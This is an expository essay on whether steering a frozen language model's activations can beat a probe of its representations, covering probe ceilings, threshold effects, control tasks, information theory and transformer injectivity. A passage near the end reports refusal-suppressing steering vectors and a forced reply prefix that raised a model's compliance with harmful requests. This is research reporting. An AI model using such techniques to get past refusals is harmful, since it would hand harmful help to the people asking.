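# Steering versus retraining: can a frozen model classify better than a probe of its own representations?

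## What a probe measures and what its ceiling means

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a neural network, usually to find out what information those states hold. The network itself does not change during this training. Probes are a standard tool for studying language models, and researchers have repeatedly found models that answer a question badly while a probe of their internal states answers it well on the same inputs.

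Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 small logic problems to the language model Qwen3-0.6B. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to reply YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it did not. Half the conclusions followed, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, such as a negation or a swapped name. The model replied YES to every problem, so it got half of them right. A probe of the model's internal states got 89.8% right on logical structures absent from the probe's training examples. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports results on a messier task, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to assign three labels to each user query, describing the capabilities the query calls for. In 29.6% of queries, the probes got all three labels right and the model's stated answer did not. The reverse happened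 in 3.6%.

One response is to repair the model's answers until they match the probe. A more ambitious one is to ask whether the model could do better than the probe, and whether it would need new weights to do so. The probe's score limits a frozen model only in a fairly narrow sense, and explaining why requires some definitions.

### Layers, probes, edits and retraining

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them: h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + block_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or representation. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the last token into a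 score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers in the layers and the output matrix. In a frozen model, the weights no longer change.

A probe predicts a label from the hidden state h at one layer, called the read layer. Most probes are linear. They compute a weighted sum w·h + b, with w and b learned from labelled examples, and classify the case as positive if the sum exceeds a threshold. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, typically a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

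Steering changes the hidden state h partway through the computation, and the remaining layers run on the changed version. The simplest edit adds the same steering vector v to the hidden state of every input, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Retraining changes the weights instead.

A linear probe contains a direction, w, that researchers often reuse as a steering vector, and Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, designed a probe for this purpose. But a direction that classifies well may barely change the model's answer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the model's answer margin only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference between the two class averages, at the same side effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested probes that could use only directions with a strong causal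 effect on later computation. These steered much better, and their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A high probe score is therefore good evidence that the information can be read from the model's representations, but rather weak evidence that steering along the probe's direction will change the answer.

### Scores with and without a threshold

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a system labels positive. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it labels negative. Qwen3-0.6B, which gave 1,200 YES replies, had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy (the share of all cases labeled correctly) all depend on where the line between positive and negative is set.

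AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on that line. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as the main measure because different kinds of probe score on different scales, and no single threshold suits all of them.

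A threshold shift changes how readily a system labels cases positive without changing how it ranks them. It trades specificity for sensitivity, or the reverse. It can also raise accuracy a great deal if the old threshold was badly placed, even though the system separates the classes no better than before.

Comparisons between answers and probes often mix the two kinds of measure. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), for instance, subtracts the 45.1% sensitivity of a model's clinical triage answers from a probe's 98.2% AUROC. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) defines the gap more cleanly, as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's Yes/No probabilities on the same items.

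### Three levels of performance

The model's own answers usually score lowest. The best probe of a layer usually scores higher. The probe ceiling is the highest score that a probe of a stated kind (linear, say) could reach on that layer's unedited hidden states. The upper limit is the score of the best possible classifier of the input itself, with unlimited labels and computation. This classifier can still fall short of 100%, because some inputs do not determine their label. Nothing that a model computes from the input alone can beat it, because processing cannot add information about the label that the input lacked (the data processing inequality).

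When a model has to choose between YES and NO, its choice depends on the score for YES minus the score for NO, which Villuri and colleagues call the margin. The margin equals u·h, where h is the final hidden state after normalisation and u is the difference between two rows of the output matrix. Because the margin is a linear function of the final state, the best linear probe of that state can do no worse than the margin. This guarantee doesn't extend to probes of a middle layer, because the later layers compute a nonlinear function of that layer's state and may extract information that no linear probe of it can. If they do, the model's ordinary answers can beat that layer's linear probe ceiling without any edit.

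The margin also shows how much of a gap is mere threshold.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Margin with one fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the smallest model every margin fell on the YES side, on average 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. Villuri and colleagues subtracted a single constant, which they fitted on other logical structures, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. That is 31 of the roughly 40 points between the answers and the probe. In the 4-billion and 8-billion models the probe's lead over the margin shrank to about 0.01. (The 8-billion model's poor free-form score has a duller cause: 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.)

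A weak answer can have other causes, and the same measurements help to separate them. If the margin ranks at chance while a probe ranks well, the output matrix lacks a direction that encodes the verdict, and no constant will help. If both rank poorly, a linear reader has little to recover. Villuri and colleagues found this second pattern in a maze task where the model had to track four to six moves on a grid. The margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58. When the answers were arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options, which is an almost perfect ranking in reverse. These results come from synthetic English problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the sizes of the gaps may not hold for medical notes or legal files, but the advice to check the margin before speaking of hidden knowledge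 probably still applies.

### Two questions in one

"Could the model do better than the probe?" runs two questions together.

- Can edited answers beat a probe of the unedited model? To test this, researchers edit the hidden states, let the model finish its computation, and compare its answers with the probe ceiling of the original states.
- Can a probe of edited states beat a probe of unedited ones? Here they make the edit, train a fresh probe at a later read layer, and compare it with a probe of the same layer in the unedited model. The model's answers play no part.

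An edit can improve the model's answers without making the classes easier to separate, and vice versa. The one-constant correction above greatly improved the answers but made the classes no easier to separate anywhere in the network. An edit could also push the classes apart at a late layer along a direction that the output matrix ignores, which would improve a probe without changing the answers.

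The kind of information an improvement adds also matters. A hidden state holds case information, meaning information about the particular input, while labelled examples supply task information, meaning how to sort inputs in general. The probe in the logic experiment was trained on more than a thousand labelled trials, whereas the model was given only an instruction. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the 0.6-billion model to 81.4%, even though the examples contained no information about the cases it then had to judge. An edit fitted with labels also adds task information, so a fair comparison gives the probe the same labels.

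### Why a measured score is not the ceiling

The probe ceiling depends on the layer and the class of probes considered. A measured probe score is the result of one fitted probe on one test set, and several ordinary choices can change it.

The choice of layer has the most visible effect on a probe's score. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 and reached 0.95–0.96 by layer 16. Gao and colleagues trained probes at every layer of six instruction-tuned models on six datasets, and their method averaged 81.9% over all layers, compared with 86.6% at the layer that did best on validation data. Two groups could report scores several points apart for the same model just because one searched the layers and the other picked one in advance.

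A probe's score also depends on which token positions it uses. A text of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states at every layer, and a probe can use the last one, average them all, or learn how much weight to give each (attention pooling). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that using the last token did worse than the other two methods in a benchmark by McKenzie and colleagues. The score does not reflect information at positions the probe leaves out.

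Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting noise, can substantially affect a probe's score. Gao and colleagues gained 3.1 points on average at the best layer by tuning the penalty's strength on validation data instead of using a preset value. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, the gain was 7.6 points, from 68.3% to 75.9%. Their tuned linear probe also scored 86.6%, about the same as the 86.4% of a much more elaborate estimator, so a nonlinear probe is not necessarily better.

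A probe trained on few labels also tends to score below the ceiling. Hidden states often have at least as many dimensions as there are labelled examples, so many different linear probes can separate the training examples perfectly. Most of these probes classify new cases less accurately than the best one would.

The choice of probe family can make the largest difference. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compares two ways of predicting the exact next word from the same hidden states, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". The model is Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and hidden states of 2,304 numbers. The first method, the logit lens, applies the model's own output matrix to the hidden state at an earlier layer. It needs no training and is linear apart from a normalisation step. The second uses a trained MLP to compute a correction to the hidden state, then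 applies the same output matrix to the corrected state.

| Prompts | Model's own answers | Logit lens, best layer | MLP probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 60.1% | 28.0% | 100.0% |
| Arithmetic | 65.7% | 68.6% | 90.4% |
| Sequences | 77.8% | 71.1% | 95.4% |
| Word transformations | 62.3% | 51.2% | 64.7% |
| Analogies | 71.6% | 45.1% | 62.9% |

The geography row is weaker evidence than it looks that the answer is present in a nonlinear form, out of reach of linear readers. The 28.0% comes from one linear reader that was not fitted to the task. A tuned lens, which learns a linear correction for each layer, raised the geography score at layer 22 from 26.0% to 69.8%. Billa also reports that an ordinary logistic probe scored above 93% at every layer, though its task seems to have been the easier one of telling prompts with one chosen answer from the rest. Only 56 of the 564 geography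 prompts had the chosen answer, so always guessing "the rest" would score 90%.

The 100.0% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the accuracy formula averages over all the prompts, including the 80% used to train the MLP. With about 2.4 million parameters and some 450 training prompts, the probe could easily have memorised them. The gap between linear and nonlinear readers may well be real, since Billa finds that the tuned lens narrows but does not close it, but 72 points is not a good estimate of its size.

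The analogy row shows most simply that a reader's score is not a ceiling on what the model can do. The unedited model answered 71.6% of the analogies correctly, a higher score than either reader reached at any layer.

A failed probe also doesn't show that a hidden state lacks the information. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with function vectors, which steer a model towards carrying out a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, these vectors steered the output even though a logit lens, a tuned lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to decode the answer.

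Measured scores can also be too high, for example when someone tries 30 layers and reports the one with the best test score. Villuri and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer using only training structures, which changed their result by no more than 0.001. An edit that beats a published probe score may have beaten only a weak probe. To show that an edit passes the ceiling, researchers need to compare it with stronger probes, trained at several layers and positions with at least as many labels as the edit had.

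### When the probe learns the task by itself

A probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model computed. If a hidden state still identifies the input, a flexible enough probe with enough labels can learn any task from it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe must label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, from a set of 45 tags. The hidden states came from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, chosen in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the corpus was labelled an adverb. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word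 and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equal on the usual measure, accuracy on real tags, but the MLP learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time, did not improve the MLP's selectivity on this task. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6, while accuracy on real tags barely changed, at 97.2%.

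The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's first and second layers. With a linear probe, the first layer had higher accuracy on real tags (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy therefore may not mean that it represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang attribute the result to the probe's use of word identity, which is easier to recover from the first layer.

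Control tasks have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that fixing one tag per word makes the control unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the ideal solution to the control is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control must come from the probe. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper concludes that a representation may itself encode enough to solve a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the representations, which reflects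 both how well a probe predicts the labels and how much effort it needs to do so.

Researchers have since adapted the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states along a model's written reasoning, where position in the chain alone partly predicts the label. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position can't explain a difference between the real probe and the control. The real probes still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

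For correctness and truth, the most informative control is often a classifier with no access to the model's states. In the logic experiment, a probe that saw states from the candidate conclusion alone reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Much of the signal came from sentences that simply looked implausible. In a test by the same researchers where models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier using ten surface features of the answer, such as length and format, beat the hidden-state probes by 12 to 13 points at 4 billion parameters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that adding hidden states to prompt features improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise.

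The probe ceiling is still a valid measure of performance when selectivity is low. If a probe labels new cases correctly, people can use its classifications however it arrived at them. Selectivity helps determine whether the probe's accuracy comes from the model's computation, the input, or the labels. That matters for judging the claim that the model "already knows" the answer and needs only a nudge to give it.

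### Probes with the shape of the model's own parts

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) groups earlier views on how complex a probe should be by the reasons behind them. Some researchers use linear probes because a network's final layer is also linear. Others use probes as complex as necessary because they want to extract all the information in the representation. A third group wants the simplest probe that still performs well because they care how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a contextual representation contains as much information about the label as the original sentence does, so a strong enough probe would measure the information in the sentence and reveal nothing about the model.

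Their own proposal is to copy the architecture of the component being studied. They chose the attention head, the part of a transformer that lets one token's vector draw on the others, and built a probe from the same equations with new weights. They trained it to recover a sentence's syntax tree and scored it in bits of usable information, meaning information that a stated class of models can extract. For BERT, a widely used language model of the time, the probe extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits in English. An older, more restricted type of probe extracted about 23, so earlier work had probably underestimated the information available to attention heads. The probe extracted far less from the states of an untrained copy of BERT.

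Pimentel and colleagues then looked at BERT's own attention heads, with their weights unchanged. None produced attention patterns that strongly resembled syntax trees. A component with the architecture of an attention head could extract the syntactic information, but whether BERT used that information, perhaps across several heads, remained open.

The important difference for steering and retraining is in the weights. Pimentel and colleagues' probe had the architecture of a head and weights trained on labelled trees, so its 28.0 bits estimate how much a retrained head could extract. A frozen model has only one setting of those weights, and any edit has to work through it. A linear probe of a middle layer has weights that can be fitted to the task, unlike the frozen model, but it lacks the nonlinear layers that follow. Its ceiling can therefore be above or below the best result an edit could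 get from the same model.

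## What an edit can add in theory

A steering vector is the same for every input, so it contains nothing about the particular case. Adding one therefore can't help a probe of the edited layer tell cases apart. It can still help the model's later layers distinguish them, and a toy network with two inputs shows why.

### The data processing inequality

Let Y be the label and h the hidden state. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about the label in bits. A label that is positive half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y | h) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows h and also knows exactly how probable each label is given each state. Mutual information is the difference:

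I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

By the data processing inequality, no function g of the representation carries more information about the label than the representation does: I(Y; g(h)) ≤ I(Y; h). To prove it, take what h and g(h) together reveal about Y and split it in two ways:

I(Y; h, g(h)) = I(Y; h) + I(Y; g(h) | h)

I(Y; h, g(h)) = I(Y; g(h)) + I(Y; h | g(h))

Anyone who knows h can compute g(h), so the last term of the top line is zero. The last term of the bottom line can't be negative. Both lines equal the same quantity, so I(Y; h) is at least I(Y; g(h)).

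A version of this result for classifiers can be shown without entropies. Suppose c is the best possible classifier of the edited state g(h). Making the edit and then applying c is one way of classifying h, so the best unrestricted classifier of h does at least as well as c, by either accuracy or AUROC.

The inequality covers edit networks of any size, because their output is a function of the state they read. If an edit network also reads states at other token positions, the limit is the information in all those states together. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) applies the same inequality to the layers of a network, none of which can contain more information than the input. If the edit only adds a vector v, subtracting v undoes it, so h + v carries exactly as much information about the label as h.

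All of this applies to a classifier that can compute any function and has access to the true probabilities. A linear probe and the remaining layers of a frozen model are both much weaker.

### Editing the layer that the probe reads

If someone adds v to every hidden state and leaves a linear probe as it was, the probe's score becomes

w·(h + v) + b = (w·h + b) + w·v

The edit adds the same constant, w·v, to every case's score, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. Sensitivity and specificity can change a lot.

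Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for negative cases and 2 for positive cases. The threshold is 2.1, which is too high. It classifies 98% of negative cases correctly but only 46% of positive cases. Adding 1.1 to every score puts the threshold halfway between the two means.

| Added to every score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy if 50% of cases are positive | Accuracy if 5% are positive | AUROC |
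|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 98% | 72% | 96% | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 2.2 | 98% | 46% | 72% | 49% | 0.92 |

The AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The difference between their scores has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is 0.92. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the difference, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

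An evaluation that reported only sensitivity would show a 38-point gain from adding 1.1. Accuracy rises by 12 points on balanced data but falls by about 12 points on data with 5% positives.

A refitted probe can cancel the edit by keeping w and replacing b with b − w·v. This restores every original score, so the linear probe ceiling of the edited layer is the same as before. Other linear edits, such as rotating the states or deleting a direction from them, can't raise the ceiling either. If the edit multiplies h by a matrix A, a probe w of the edited states computes w·(Ah), a weighted sum of the original numbers, and a linear probe of the unedited states could have used those weights directly. A measured score might still change, because a penalised probe trained on few labels can fit rescaled states better or worse.

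A refitted multilayer perceptron can also absorb an added vector, by adjusting the biases of its first layer. Without refitting, the vector may change how the perceptron ranks examples. The effect on the model's own answer depends on where the vector is added. Adding it to the final state after normalisation shifts every YES-minus-NO margin by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Adding it just before normalisation can change the ranking somewhat, because the model then divides each state by that state's length.

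### Editing an earlier layer

Two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The label is positive when exactly one of them is 1 (XOR, or exclusive or). The next layer computes s = x1 + x2 and outputs two numbers, a = s and b = max(0, s − 2). The function max(0, ·), a common nonlinearity in neural networks, keeps b at zero unless s exceeds 2. The edit adds 1 to x1 in every case.

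| x1, x2 | Label | a, b without the edit | a, b with the edit | a − 2b − 1 with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 1 | 0 |

Without the edit, b is always 0, so a linear probe can use only a. The positive cases are at a = 1, with negatives on both sides, so one threshold can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which caps accuracy at 75%. The AUROC is only 0.5, because a positive scores above half the negatives and below the other half. With the edit, a − 2b − 1 equals the label in every case, so a linear probe can reach 100% accuracy.

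The edit added no information, because the unedited a already determined the label. A nonlinear probe that tested whether a equals 1 would have scored 100%. The edit changed where the inputs fall relative to the bend in b. Before the edit, no input went past the bend, so that part of the layer did nothing. Adding 1 to x1 has the same effect on b as retraining its constant from −2 to −1.

With suitable probe weights, any addition strictly between 0 and 2 works. At 2 or above, every input lies at or beyond the bend, so b rises in step with s and the ceiling drops back to 75%. A negative addition leaves b at 0 for all inputs. This range can't be worked out from the task's labels without some knowledge of the frozen layer, which is one reason to search for a vector by running the model instead of choosing it from the probe's weights.

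Now suppose the layer outputs only b. Without the edit, b is constant and carries 0 bits about the label. With the edit, b = 1 in a quarter of cases, all of them negative, and b = 0 in the rest, of which two thirds are positive. The remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so b now carries 0.31 bits. Adding 1.5 instead of 1 would give b a different value for each value of s, so b would carry the full 1 bit, though a linear probe of b would still reach only 75% accuracy.

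This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the information in a layer's output to what that layer's own input carries. The edited inputs carried 1 bit throughout, and the edit stopped the layer from discarding it. The inequality allows a later layer of an edited network to carry more information than the same layer of the unedited one.

Two changes to the example would each make a fixed vector useless. First, if the layer is linear, with output Mh + c, adding v to h only shifts the output by the constant Mv, which a refitted linear probe can undo. The same is true of any number of linear layers in a row. Second, if the layer's output depends only on x1, adding a constant won't reveal whether x1 and x2 differ. An edit network that takes both inputs could compute the label and write it into x1, but then the edit network would do most of the classifying.

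Language models have nonlinear components in every layer, so in theory, adding a fixed vector to a layer can separate classes that a linear probe of the unedited layer can't. But the theory gives no reason to expect a trained model's nonlinearities to be where they would help with a given task. Researchers have tested whether they are by training a vector to separate the classes in later layers.

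### Usable information

Mutual information doesn't reflect the improvement in the XOR example, because the layer that outputs both a and b carries 1 bit about the label before and after the edit. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that does reflect it.

Their definition starts with a set V of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers. Each reader f takes an input x and returns a probability for every possible label. The usable uncertainty H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log f[x](y) that any reader in V can reach, where y is the true label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that receive no input. The difference is the usable information:

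I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues also require that a reader can ignore its input, so extra input never makes the best prediction worse. Usable information equals mutual information when V contains every possible reader, and is proportional to R² (the share of variance a regression explains) when V contains linear regressions of a particular form.

In the XOR example, take V to be logistic classifiers, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. Without the edit the usable information is 0 bits. The positives lie exactly between the negatives, so tilting the weighted sum either way costs more on one side than it gains on the other, and the best classifier gives every case a probability of one half. With the edit the usable information is 1 bit. (A threshold could reach 75% accuracy even at 0 bits, because accuracy counts a confident mistake the same as a narrow one.)

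Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose key can in principle be worked out. The message contains as much information about any label as its plain text does, but an ordinary language classifier can use almost none of it until the message is decrypted. Usable information therefore does not obey the data processing inequality, since decryption increases it. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes it a better measure for machine learning, because the purpose of a network is to compute useful features.

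*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction for representations. A layer that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with the label but low usable information about it. The paper also defines a conditional version, the information in a representation that readers can use beyond what another variable already gives them. If that variable were the model's own answer, this would measure what a probe adds to the answer.

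The frozen layers above an edit can be described in the same way. Each choice of v gives a different function of h, which is the rest of the model applied to h + v. A vector for a layer of d numbers has d adjustable values, and a linear probe of that layer has d + 1, so the two sets of functions are about equally large. But the probe's functions are weighted sums of h, while the steered model's are whatever the fixed later layers can compute from h + v.

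Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For linear readers with bounded inputs, labels and weights, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. No comparable guarantee exists for mutual information in high dimensions, where current estimators have known biases or very high variance.

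### Do language models discard information?

The version of the XOR layer that outputs only b destroys information. If language models often did the same, an early edit could sometimes preserve information that every later layer would otherwise lack. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that language models essentially never lose information this way. A function is injective if it gives different outputs for different inputs. Their theorem covers standard text-generating transformers that start with random weights and are trained for any finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps. In such a model, any two different prompts have different final hidden states at the last token with probability one.

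The proof considers two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. A transformer's operations are smooth enough that this function is "real-analytic", meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out "zero everywhere" by constructing weights that keep the two prompts apart. If the prompts differ at the last token, the final state can copy that token's vector, and if they differ earlier, one attention head can attend to the first difference. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final state. A gradient descent step can't map a region of weights with volume to a set without any, so this probability remains zero after training.

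Someone can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two words identical vectors. The proof also doesn't cover quantisation (rounding numbers to a coarse grid) or non-smooth functions such as max(0, ·). The XOR layer is an exception because it uses a non-smooth function and weights hand-picked for illustration.

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the result on 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical final states in any model they tried. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. That gave over 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again without a match. Their algorithm SipIt recovers text from hidden states by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from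 GPT-2 Small without an error.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theorem to the last-token state at every layer and ran separate tests on Llama and Qwen models. At normal precision and with states rounded to 8 bits per number, he found no matches. With the states of Llama 3.1 8B rounded to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs became identical, mostly in the deeper layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues found no matches at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the states.) He also points out that the guarantee about training holds for ideal real numbers. A computer stores weights on a finite grid, where the argument about volume no longer applies, so for real models the evidence is the failure to find matches among a tiny share of possible prompts.

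If different prompts always have different states, I(Y; h) at every layer equals the information about Y in the input. This supports Pimentel and colleagues' objection to probes of unlimited strength. The theorem also holds for random starting weights, so an untrained model preserves the same amount of information as a trained one.

An experiment in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) shows how far the preserved information is from being usable. Badger froze a model, took the final state at the last token of a text, and trained a separate decoder network to reproduce the whole text from that state. With texts of 512 tokens, the decoder got 5.6% of tokens right for Qwen3-0.6B, 5.3% for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, and 4.7% for a small untrained transformer. Accuracy was higher for shorter texts, at around 35% for 16 tokens.

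The same procedure recovered 33.5% of 512 tokens when the frozen model was a transformer that Badger had trained to retain its input, and 77% with another architecture, so the decoder wasn't the main obstacle. Badger concludes that language model states contain little information about their input, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe or an inversion method fails. These conclusions conflict only if both use "information" in the same sense. Badger measured what a decoder could learn to extract with about 24 hours of computation on one H100 graphics processor, which is the information usable by a particular and fairly generous set of decoders. SipIt has more to work with, and it succeeds partly because it uses the hidden state at every position and runs the original model to check each guess.

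A model may keep a yes-or-no label, which is at most one bit, in an easily readable form even when the exact wording of the text can't be recovered. For classification, then, the main limit on a frozen model is probably what its layers compute from the information they have. Edits of the first XOR kind, which make existing information easier to read, could help, but there is probably little need for edits that prevent information from being deleted. Coarsely rounded states may be an exception.

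### States that no prompt can produce

Steering might also be valuable because it puts a model into states that no prompt can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that it reaches such states. A vocabulary and a maximum prompt length allow only finitely many prompts, and these produce finitely many points in a space of real numbers. Adding a vector to one of those points almost certainly gives a point that no prompt produces.

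Mishra and colleagues prove this for random vectors and for vectors computed as the difference between two class averages. The second case is harder to prove because such a vector depends on the same weights that determine the points. They also consider a vector chosen to make a steered state match another prompt's state at one token. The match almost surely fails at the next token.

Their experiments steered three models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer with one vector that suppresses refusals and another that induces an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from unedited states but failed at the first token on every steered state. When the researchers accepted the nearest available token at each position, they usually got back the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

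The theorem gives only limited support for steering. It rules out only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt might come. It also holds for vectors of any length, including ones far too small to change a single answer, so a state that no prompt can reach may still produce the same answers as one that a prompt can reach.

Conversely, different states can lead to similar behaviour. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant replies before a new request. As the number of examples grew, Llama 3.2 1B complied more often, yet its states moved further from the steered ones. In another test, forcing replies to begin with the word "Here" raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 3.8% to 92.8%, close to the 99.0% from steering. For a version of the model with extra safety training, compliance was 0% with the forced word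 and 91.0% with steering, so a prompt-like method doesn't always match the effect of steering.

Whether a steered model classifies better than a prompted one therefore needs its own test. Prompt tuning, which trains input vectors that correspond to no words, can also reach states that no text produces, though it has its own limits. The later layers may be less accurate on such states, because training fitted them only to states that text produces.

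### Information about the case and about the task

The +1 in the XOR example contained no information about any individual case, but someone who didn't know the labelling rule would have had no reason to add it.

A slightly different example separates the two kinds of information. Suppose a task follows one of two equally likely rules: the label is positive when x1 and x2 differ, or it is positive when they match. Someone who sees the case (1, 0) without knowing the rule learns nothing about its label. One labelled example from the same task, such as (0, 0) with a negative label, shows that the first rule applies, so (1, 0) is positive. With X for the new case, Y for its label and D for the labelled example, I(Y; X) = 0 and I(Y; D) = 0, but I(Y; X, D) = 1 bit.

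The usual form of the data processing inequality doesn't show this, because it assumes that the true probabilities, and hence the rule, are already known, which makes D useless. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) object to mutual information in probing for this reason and replace it with a measure for an agent that has to learn the probabilities from finite data. For such an agent, more data can add information, processing can help, and information can even hurt. They suggest that this is a natural way to express how easy a label is to extract from a representation.

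A neural network mostly holds what it has learned from training in its weights and information about the current input in its hidden states. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) locates everything that a network has learned from its training data in its weights. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) quantifies this as I(w; D), the information that the weights w contain about the dataset D. It is zero if the weights are pure noise and very large if they memorise the dataset. The division between weights and hidden states is a little too neat, as Badger acknowledges. For instance, worked examples in a prompt add task information to the hidden states without changing any weights.

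A trained steering vector belongs with the weights in this scheme, even though the model adds it to a hidden state, because it depends on the labelled examples and stays the same from case to case. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has only 4,096 numbers, which can store at most 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each, while the model has about 8 billion weights. That may be enough when the task information is a choice between things the model can already compute, as with the two rules above. Steering is less promising when the task needs a computation that the frozen layers don't perform for any setting of the vector.

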